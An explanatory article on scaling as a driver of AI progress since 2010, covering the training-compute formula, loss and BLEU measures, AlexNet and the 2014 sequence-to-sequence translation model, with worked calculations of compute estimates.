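# Scaling as a driver of AI progress since 2010: larger models, sequence-to-sequence learning, and whether scaling is self-improvement

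## Model size, data, compute and how performance is measured

Scaling, in machine learning, means improving a neural network by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation to train it. From about 2010 researchers used larger networks to recognise speech and images, then to translate between languages, and later to write text and code. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google published work on a translation model that many people now cite as an early statement of the belief that a large enough network with enough data will succeed. People still disagree about how much of the later progress came from size and how much from better methods, and about whether such progress amounts to AI improving itself. Both disputes depend on a few quantities, and people often use the words for them loosely.

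### A network and its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The results become the input of the next layer. For a given layout, the parameters determine which function the network computes, and training sets their values automatically.

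A language model is a network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used English web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Training consists of small corrections, repeated a great many times. Each one starts from a loss, a number that is high when the network predicts badly. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, gives the basic rule as

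$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \frac{d\ell}{d\theta}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The derivative gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so the rule moves the parameter the other way. If the learning rate is too high, training can become unstable; if it is too low, training takes very long or gets stuck.

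Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. After "she went" the network gives "out" a probability of 0.5, "home" 0.3 and "away" 0.2, and the training text continues with "home". The loss is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.20. The network computes these probabilities from a raw score for each word, and each score includes one adjustable constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to each constant is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct, which gives 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the three constants therefore change by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02. This raises the probability of "home" to 0.324 and lowers the loss to 1.13. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once and averages over a batch of many tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' standard set-up, a batch held about 524,000 tokens and a run made 250,000 updates.

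### Parameters, tokens and training compute

The size of a model, $N$, is its number of parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion. It is a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models since 2017. For a Transformer of standard proportions, Kaplan and colleagues give $N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula yields 174 billion. The remainder is mostly the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues leave that table out of $N$ because the trends are cleaner without it, so two sources can report slightly different sizes for the same model.

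The amount of data, $D$, is the number of tokens the model processes in training (for an image model, the number of examples). This can differ from the amount of text its developers collected. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a collection of roughly 500 billion tokens and a training run of 300 billion. The run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and through less than half of the filtered web pages.

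Training compute, $C$, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by one number and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. The backward pass computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer's parameters, which are needed to correct them, and with respect to the layer's inputs, which are needed to carry the error back to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together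 they add four. Correcting the parameters adds little because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

For GPT-3 the formula gives

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Brown and colleagues report $3.14 \times 10^{23}$, because they start from an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing $10^{15}$ operations every second would need about 3,640 days, or ten years. Their figures for some other models of the period show how $N$ and $D$ trade against each other:

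| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Operations per parameter per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.355 | 2,000 | 6 | $4.26 \times 10^{21}$ |
| GPT-3 2.7B (a smaller version) | 2.65 | 300 | 6 | $4.77 \times 10^{21}$ |
| T5-11B | 11 | 1,000 | 3 | $3.30 \times 10^{22}$ |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 | 300 | 6 | $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ |

The first two models used nearly the same amount of training compute, although one is more than seven times the size of the other. "Bigger" can therefore refer to either model size or training compute.

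T5-11B has a 3 in its row because half of the network reads the input and the other half writes the output, so each token is processed by only half the parameters. The formula also needs adjusting for mixtures of experts, which include many recent models. These send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the parameters active per token. Image networks reuse the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so they perform far more than two operations per parameter. The formula also ignores the compute used by attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to earlier ones. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* treats this omission as acceptable for training on shorter texts, and Brown and colleagues put attention at usually under 10% of the total compute for the models they list.

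For many models, the inputs to the formula are not public. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the research group's database of AI models, notes that papers often fail to state compute, model size or dataset size clearly. A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the training time, the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that peak the run achieved. A thousand chips with a peak of $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, running at 30% of it, would take about 110 days to reach GPT-3's total. The last factor is the weak point. Epoch AI collected values from 25% to 62% in large training runs, and a wrong guess can put the estimate off by a factor of two. That error is tolerable when the models being compared differ by factors of thousands.

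### Loss, perplexity and BLEU

For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Neubig uses the sentence "she went home", which takes four predictions, one for each word and one for an end marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, the negative logarithms are 2.77, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. A model that predicted every token correctly with complete certainty would have a loss of zero, but no real model reaches zero because text is not fully predictable.

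Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here $e^{1.39}$ is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity carries the same information as the loss but makes differences look larger. On the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, while the previous best in the same kind of test was 35.8. Perplexity fell by 43% and loss by 16% (from 3.58 to 3.02).

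Both measures depend on how the text is split into tokens. If another model splits the same sentence into eight tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, even though it predicts the sentence no better. The test text must also be absent from the training data. Brown and colleagues dropped several standard tests because GPT-3's training data contained the Wikipedia articles used in them.

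Translation has its own measure, BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It calculates what fraction of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, lowered if the output is too short, and is usually written on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if the reference is "the train leaves at nine tonight" and the output is "the train leaves at nine tomorrow", five of six words match, as do four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76, so the score is 76. The output "the train departs at nine tonight" is a correct translation, but it scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

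In practice, researchers pool the counts over thousands of sentences, so such accidents partly cancel out and zeros are rare. BLEU scores from different papers are still hard to compare because scoring methods vary. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations under several common ways of preparing the text and found differences of up to 1.8 points. Adding a second reference translation raised one system's English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. For several influential translation papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, Post could not tell how the text had been prepared for scoring. A gap of about one point between two papers may therefore not reflect a difference in translation quality.

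### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

The loss averages over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any given task. If a page of 1,000 tokens contains the answer to one sum, raising a model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 99% lowers the average loss by less than 0.005. That drop is hard to notice, even though the model has gone from useless to reliable for someone who needs it to do sums.

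Loss can also fall while accuracy stays the same. If the probability of the correct word rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong word stays at 0.4, the loss on that token drops by 1.1, which is a lot. But the model's first choice is still wrong, so its score on a test that counts right answers doesn't change.

A model's performance also depends on how people present the task. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. With the same parameters, GPT-3 got 76.2% right when it simply continued the text and 86.4% when the prompt first showed several solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. Brown and colleagues explain that an ordinary language model is given no indication that the passage must end after one word, so it assigns some probability to continuations that are good English but wrong answers. The examples in the prompt remove that uncertainty. With only one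 solved example, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, which was lower than with none.

Loss is still informative. Across models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with consistent gains over a broad range of language tasks. But even the largest model struggled on some tasks, such as ANLI, a set of deliberately hard inference questions. As a rough rule of thumb, I would say loss is a better guide to average performance over many tasks than to performance on any one of them, where it is a poor guide.

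### Three things that "scaling" can mean

Scaling a model can mean giving it more parameters or training it for longer, on more tokens. By the formula above, doubling $N$ raises training compute exactly as much as doubling $D$. One may still lower the loss more than the other, and researchers use fitted formulas known as scaling laws to estimate which.

In a third sense, scaling means using more computation when running the finished model. This needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. For GPT-3 that is $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate working before it answers uses a hundred times the compute of one that writes 1,000, with no change to its parameters. The total compute spent on use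 can also exceed the compute spent on training. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, while running it takes about $2N$ per token, so the two totals are equal once users have put $3D$ tokens through the model, which is 900 billion for GPT-3.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, at 4.6-fold in a year as of November 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

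Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts at a task and training then favours the successful ones, makes training harder to separate from use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, another to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual six operations per parameter to update the model. If the reference model is the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter per token, including four for the first two passes, which run models without updating them.

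Arguments about scaling since 2010 have mostly concerned larger models and longer training runs, which are the main subject here. Computation used to run a trained model matters mainly in more recent years, when developers began to rely on it as a separate source of gains.

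## Larger networks in speech and image recognition, 2010 to 2014

Before anyone trained very large neural networks, researchers working on text had found that simple methods improved a great deal with more data. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker's ability to choose between words people confuse, such as "then" and "than". They had a fixed amount of time, and before spending it on new algorithms, they tried training existing ones on far more text.

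The task suits such an experiment because nobody has to label the examples by hand. Well-edited text already contains the right word, so a program can hide it and use it as the answer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times the largest training set previously used for the problem, and trained four simple learners on growing portions of it. Accuracy kept rising for all four, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in data. Going from a million words to a billion cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". Letting three of the learners vote, a popular refinement at the time, helped with small training sets but lowered accuracy with the largest.

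Banko and Brill concluded only that the field should reconsider how it divided its time and money between collecting data and improving methods, though people often cite their result as proof that more data beats cleverer methods. They also noted that few problems come with free labels. When they let a committee of ten classifiers label new text for its own training, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million.

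Google took the same approach much further. In 2006 Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* described a training corpus of a trillion words from public web pages. N-gram models, which store how often each short run of words occurs, were then usually trained on a few billion words at most. To estimate how likely "nine" is after "train leaves at", an n-gram model divides the count of "train leaves at nine" by the count of "train leaves at". Many reasonable runs never occur in the training text, so the model also needs a rule for unseen ones. The best rule of the period, Kneser-Ney smoothing, required a lot of computation on very large collections.

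Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, replaced Kneser-Ney smoothing with a rule called Stupid Backoff. If a run of words is missing from the training text, the model drops the first word, looks up the remaining words, such as "leaves at nine", and multiplies the result by 0.4. The resulting scores are not proper probabilities, but the rule's quality approached that of Kneser-Ney as the training text grew to as many as 2 trillion tokens.

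The largest of these models held 300 billion n-grams, more entries than GPT-3 has parameters. But an n-gram model stores counts of exact word sequences, so its counts for "the train leaves" don't help it predict "the bus departs". A neural network uses the same parameters for both sentences, so what it learns from one can improve its predictions for the other. The obstacle was the computation needed to train a large enough network.

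### Graphics processors and handwritten digits

Thousands of multiplications within a network layer can run at the same time because none depends on the others. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores, while a graphics processor (GPU), built to compute many pixels at once, has hundreds of simple arithmetic units and can fetch data from its memory much faster. Programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to express the problem as drawing operations until 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

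In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used one of these cards to test whether the complicated methods of the day were necessary. The best published systems on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, used specialised layouts or trained their layers one at a time without labels before the main training. Many researchers thought plain networks with many layers were almost impossible to train, because the correction signal shrinks as it travels back through the layers. If each layer halves the signal, about a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that such networks might just need more training.

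They trained five plain networks with the standard algorithm on slightly rotated, stretched and distorted copies of the digits, so that the same image rarely appeared twice.

| Hidden layers (units in each) | Parameters (millions) | Test error | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23.4 |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44.2 |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 66.7 |
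| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 114.5 |
| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 107.7 |

The previous record was 0.39%. The card ran the training steps about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so the best network, which trained in 114.5 hours, would otherwise have taken around six months. That run made more than $10^{15}$ parameter updates, or somewhere near $10^{16}$ FLOP at roughly six operations per update.

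The record is weak evidence, since 0.35% and 0.39% differ by four digits out of 10,000. The steady fall in error over the first four rows is more convincing. But the network in the last row did worse than the third and fourth, even though it had more parameters than the third and more layers than any other. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) reached 0.31% by combining several such networks.

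### Speech recognition

Older methods had nearly solved the small problem of recognising digits. Speech recognition was a larger problem and further from being solved, and companies already had products that depended on it. Speech recognisers of the time cut the sound into short slices and used a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, to estimate which fragment of a speech sound each slice contained. A second model then assembled the fragments into words. Around 2010, researchers began to replace the Gaussian mixture with a deep neural network and left the rest of the system largely unchanged.

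In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM pooled their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. On one test of telephone conversations, a good conventional system trained on 309 hours of speech got 27.4% of words wrong. A network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on the same recordings, got 18.5% wrong. The conventional approach needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. On Google's voice input, a network trained on 5,870 hours had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for a conventional system trained on more data.

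In speech recognition, changing the model helped about as much as using six times the data, the opposite of what a reader of Banko and Brill might expect. The improvement came from arranging the parameters in more successive layers, not from having more of them. Hinton and colleagues compared the seven-layer network, which had about 45 million parameters, with a network of roughly equal size that had all its hidden units in one wide layer. On a second telephone test, the deep network had an error rate of about 17%, and the wide one a little over 22%.

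### A billion parameters without labels

Google also tested the effect of size directly. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) suspected that networks trained without labels learned only simple features, such as edges, because researchers were shrinking their datasets and models to finish training in a practical time. They built a network with a billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million, and trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

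The team trained the network on single unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had to compress and reconstruct each frame, with a penalty that kept most of its units inactive at any moment. It was too big for one machine, so the team split each copy across 169 machines and ran five copies on different parts of the data.

Le and colleagues then looked for single units that responded to particular things. The best unit for faces separated faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and to human bodies. When the team removed pictures with detectable faces from the training data and trained again, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from those pictures. The team also ran older methods on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and none got above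 72.5% on faces, so the network's design accounted for about nine percentage points of accuracy on equal hardware.

For a more practical test, they added a classifier and trained the whole network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 22,000 categories, it named the right one 15.8% of the time, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Without the earlier training on unlabelled YouTube video, the same network reached 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on that training. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, the network scored 19.2% with the YouTube training and 16.1% without it, slightly below the existing record of 16.7%.

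### Why Sutskever expected size to matter

Ilya Sutskever, who was a doctoral student in Hinton's group in Toronto during these years, later traced his confidence in large networks to 2010. That year his fellow student James Martens devised the Hessian-free optimizer, a training method that accounts for how the slope of the loss changes as the network's weights change. Martens used it to train a ten-layer network from scratch, without the customary training of one layer at a time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, recorded before the 2020 pandemic, Sutskever recalled connecting this result to the speed of human vision. A person can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, and a neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. He reasoned that ten steps of massively parallel computation must be enough for vision, and that a ten-layer network performs ten such steps.

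He gave the same argument to Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, and explained the rest of his reasoning. In his view, the main question about any model is whether some setting of its parameters would solve the problem. No training method will help if no such setting exists, but if one does, all that remains is to get the data and train the model. He concluded that someone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed".

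The argument does not show that training can find good parameters, even if they exist. Martens's result partly filled this gap by showing that training could work at ten layers. The comparison with the brain also does not establish how large the layers must be. Le and colleagues noted that the human visual cortex had a million times more neurons and connections than their network. Sutskever told Fridman that his main doubt was also about scale, namely whether there would be enough computing power for a convincing result. That doubt went away when Alex Krizhevsky, another student in the group, wrote extremely fast GPU code for convolutional networks.

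Both interviews took place after the success they explain, so they probably overstate how firm the expectation was. Still, the two accounts agree closely and are consistent with what the three men did next.

### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now known as AlexNet. In a convolutional network, small filters slide across the picture and apply the same parameters at every position, so a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima and Yann LeCun had developed such networks decades earlier.

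AlexNet has 60 million parameters in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, using two consumer graphics cards (Nvidia GTX 580s) with 3 GB of memory each. One card could not hold the network, so he put half of the filters on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training went through all the photographs about 90 times and took five to six days.

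One forward pass takes about 1.4 billion operations, or about 23 per parameter. The whole training run therefore takes between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, about forty times as much as the digit network used two years earlier.

The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the system's five best guesses did not include the right label. On the 2010 ImageNet competition data, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier result. (The abstract on the conference website gives 18.9% for AlexNet.) In the 2012 competition, the winning entry had an error of 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger release of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the competition's pictures had an error of 18.2%, so one network accounted for about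 eight of the eleven percentage points between first and second place.

AlexNet also did far better than the much larger Google network built by Le and colleagues. On the 10,000-category version of ImageNet, AlexNet put the right label first 32.6% of the time, against 19.2% for Google's network. The two teams split the images into training and test sets differently, but that cannot account for such a gap. AlexNet had about a sixteenth of the parameters and used two graphics cards, while Google's network used a thousand machines.

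### What size contributed and what the methods contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of their design by adding or removing them. The table gives the fall in error in percentage points. The comparisons come from two different years of the competition, so the figures should not be added together.

| Change | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
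| Keeping a middle layer instead of removing it | about 2 | not given |
| First training on a larger ImageNet release, with one more layer | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalising each unit's output by that of its neighbours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes of colour in training pictures | over 1 | not given |
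| Overlapping the regions that the network summarises | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first two rows concern network size, but the parameter count barely changes in either. Krizhevsky kept the total number of parameters about the same when he halved the number of filters, and each convolutional layer holds only a small fraction of the total. Those filters and layers do account for much of the computation, however. The third row comes closest to testing the effect of more data, but the extra layer makes that effect harder to isolate.

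These differences are all much smaller than the 8.7 points of top-5 error by which AlexNet beat earlier systems on the 2010 pictures. With half the filters, AlexNet would still have won by about 7.5 points. The table omits three techniques that people usually credit for the result, because the paper gives no final error for the network without them.

The first is the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Older units used an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so learning almost stops there. In a test on a smaller set of pictures, a network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times faster than one with the older units. If that factor held for AlexNet, training with the older units would have taken more than a month instead of six days.

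Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. At each training step, it switched off a random half of the units in two of the large layers, so no unit could rely on particular others being present. This roughly doubled the number of steps needed. Data augmentation also reduces overfitting. Training on random crops and mirror images multiplied the number of distinct training pictures by 2,048, although these were very similar to one another. The network overfitted substantially when either technique was left out, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that without the crops they would have had to use much smaller networks.

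A reasonable objection is that this progress came from better methods, not scale. A team with the same GPUs but without convolution, ReLUs, dropout and well-written GPU code would not have won. Later researchers also found ways to match AlexNet with much less computation. The usual reply is that these methods mattered because they made a larger network trainable. ReLUs and fast code cut the training time to days, while dropout and augmentation kept a network with 60 million parameters from memorising its 1.2 million training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues took this view, and expected their results to improve with just faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

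The reply holds up well for those techniques. It doesn't cover normalisation or overlapping regions, which simply lowered the error a little, and it is weakest on convolution. Sharing filters across positions helps a network of any size, because it allows far more computation per parameter and learning from far fewer examples. Le and colleagues had deliberately avoided sharing, and their network's billion parameters did not make up for it, although the comparison is loose because they relied on unlabelled video and their design differed in other ways.

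Size and method each made the other more effective, and the result needed both, so the credit can't be divided cleanly between them. A small convolutional network with all of these refinements would have had too little capacity for 1,000 categories, and a large one without them would have overfitted or taken too long to train.

In the following years the winning vision networks grew mainly in depth. Sutskever told Beyer in 2015 that the best ones were deeper every year and had reached 25 layers or more, and he regarded depth, the number of sequential steps, as the source of their power. Parameter count alone remained a poor guide to a network's power. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) reported a network with 15 billion parameters, 250 times as many as AlexNet. It had three layers and learned without labels from about 99 million Flickr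 images, in eight days on 98 GPU nodes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They called the results encouraging but preliminary.

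## The 2014 sequence-to-sequence model and what it showed about size

The networks that won at speech and image recognition had fixed input and output sizes. AlexNet, for example, always took the same number of pixels and produced 1,000 probabilities. The input size was fixed because a fully connected layer has one parameter for every pairing of an input number with a unit, so a layer built for 6,000 numbers has no parameters for a 6,001st. But sentences vary in length, and a translation often has more or fewer words than the original. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) overcame this restriction with a large network that assumed almost nothing about language.

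### Earlier attempts

A recurrent network can take input of any length because it reads one word at a time. It carries a state, which is a list of numbers, and updates the state at every step with the same parameters:

$$h_t = \operatorname{sigm}(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = W^{yh}h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers representing the $t$-th word, $h_t$ is the state after that word, $y_t$ is the output, and sigm maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The network gives one output for each input, which suits tasks such as marking each word as a noun or a verb. But in translation, the input and output can differ in length and word order.

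Standard translation systems at the time were phrase-based. They stored translations of short phrases, with statistics from bilingual text, and searched for a combination that scored well on both those statistics and an n-gram model of fluency. Researchers mostly used neural networks at the end, to rescore the candidate translations.

Sutskever and colleagues credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with being the first, in 2013, to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers and then back into a sentence. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom read the source sentence with a convolutional network, which lost the word order. In 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues used recurrent networks both to read the source and to write the translation, but mainly as a component of a phrase-based system. Networks of this kind did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed this with attention,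 which lets the network use individual source words as it generates the translation. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le kept the simpler design without attention and made the network deeper.

### How the model translates a sentence

The model consists of two LSTMs (Long Short-Term Memory networks). One, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and the other, the decoder, writes the translation. In a plain recurrent network, old information fades because every step transforms the whole state. An LSTM cell instead keeps a stored number $c$ and changes it by

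$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its previous output. When $f_t$ stays near 1, the cell keeps its number for many steps. Sutskever, in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest blog post from January 2015, advises starting $f_t$ at a high value for tasks with very long gaps. At the usual starting value of 0.5, about a thousandth of a stored number would survive ten steps.

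When the model translates "She likes apples" into French as "Elle aime les pommes", its encoder reads the English words in reverse order, for reasons explained below. It looks up the 1,000 numbers that stand for "apples", passes them through its four layers and updates its state. It does the same for "likes" and "she", and finally for a marker that ends the sentence. Its state now holds 8,000 numbers, because each of the four layers has 1,000 cells and each cell has a stored number and an output. The decoder receives only this list, $v$, which has the same length whether the sentence has three words or sixty.

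The decoder starts with $v$ as its own state and gives a probability to each of the 80,000 French words it knows. Suppose "elle" gets 0.55. The decoder takes "elle" as its next input, updates its state and gives "aime" 0.4. It goes on to "les" with 0.9, "pommes" with 0.95 and the end marker with 0.9. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these five numbers, about 0.17. In general,

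$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

where the $x$'s are the $T$ source words and the $y$'s are the $T'$ words of the translation. The two lengths are independent. The end marker is what makes this work, since the model itself assigns a probability to stopping after each word. Without it, "Elle aime" and "Elle aime les pommes" would not be competing answers, only an opening and its continuation.

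Training increases the average log of this probability over all the sentence pairs. At each position, the decoder receives the correct earlier words rather than its own predictions.

To translate a new sentence, the system searches for a probable output. It cannot score every possible one, since a vocabulary of 80,000 words gives 6.4 billion two-word openings alone. Beam search keeps only the few most probable openings at each step. With a beam of two, suppose the first step leaves "elle" at 0.55 and "les" at 0.35. The system extends both with every word in the vocabulary and keeps the two most probable results, "les pommes" at 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315 and "elle aime" at 0.22. Extending the first gives "Les pommes lui plaisent", also a correct translation, with a final probability of about 0.12. Extending the second gives "Elle aime les pommes" at 0.17, so the system chooses that. A beam of one,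 which always takes the most probable next word, would have found the same answer here, and in the 2014 tests it did nearly as well as wider beams.

### Set-up and training compute

Sutskever and colleagues trained the model on 12 million English-French sentence pairs, containing 304 million English words and 348 million French words. They replaced every word outside the vocabulary with a marker for unknown words. In one test translation, an Audi board member's name therefore appears as "Ulrich" followed by the marker, which counts as an error in BLEU scoring.

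Of the model's 384 million parameters, only 64 million are in the recurrent layers:

| Part | Parameters (millions) | Training words that pass through it (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Table of English words (160,000 × 1,000) | 160 | look-up only |
| Table of French words (80,000 × 1,000) | 80 | look-up only |
| Encoder layers | 32 | 304 |
| Decoder layers | 32 | 348 |
| Output layer (1,000 × 80,000) | 80 | 348 |

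The two tables, known as embeddings, hold 240 million parameters but cost almost no computation. For each word the model copies out one row of 1,000 numbers and leaves the rest of the table alone. Every other parameter takes part in a multiplication each time a word passes through its part of the network. Training went through the data 7.5 times, and at six operations per parameter and word that makes a factor of 45:

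$$45 \times (32\text{M} \times 304\text{M} + 112\text{M} \times 348\text{M}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about five times the compute for AlexNet. More than half of it went into the output layer, which scores 80,000 words at every step.

One GPU processed about 1,700 words a second, which was too slow. The team moved to an eight-GPU machine, gave each of the four layers its own GPU and divided the output layer among the other four. The speed rose to 6,300 words a second. At that rate, 7.5 passes through 652 million words take nine days, close to the reported time of about ten.

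Most of the other training choices were simple. The learning rate stayed at 0.7 for five passes through the data, then halved every half pass. Grouping sentences of similar length into the same batch doubled the speed, because long sentences no longer delayed short ones. One safeguard was specific to recurrent networks, whose corrections can suddenly become enormous. Whenever the length of the gradient (the list of all the derivatives) exceeded 5, the team scaled it back to 5. Sutskever wrote in the blog post that without such a limit, training can fail or require a tiny learning rate.

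Published estimates of the training compute are much higher than $2.2 \times 10^{18}$. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute used by well-known models, gives two figures for a single model. The first multiplies all 380 million parameters by the number of words in both languages. This overcounts by treating the embeddings as if they did arithmetic and by including the decoder's parameters for English words and the encoder's for French words. The printed result is $7.3 \times 10^{18}$, but the factors actually multiply to $1.1 \times 10^{19}$. The second figure assumes that eight Nvidia K20 GPUs ran at 33% of their peak speed for ten days. The operation count above implies only about 10%, which is plausible because eight GPUs were only 3.7 times as fast as one.

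Two other estimates are higher. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* counts all five networks that the team trained for its best result, and its figure is exactly five times the hardware estimate. Epoch AI lists $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ without a derivation, but this figure probably comes from OpenAI's first calculation, since it equals five times the corrected product of that calculation.

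| Estimate | Networks | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only parameters that multiply | 1 | $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| OpenAI, all parameters, as printed | 1 | $7.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| OpenAI, GPU time | 1 | $8.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Only parameters that multiply | 5 | $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ |
| OpenAI, GPU time | 5 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Epoch AI | probably 5 | $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ |

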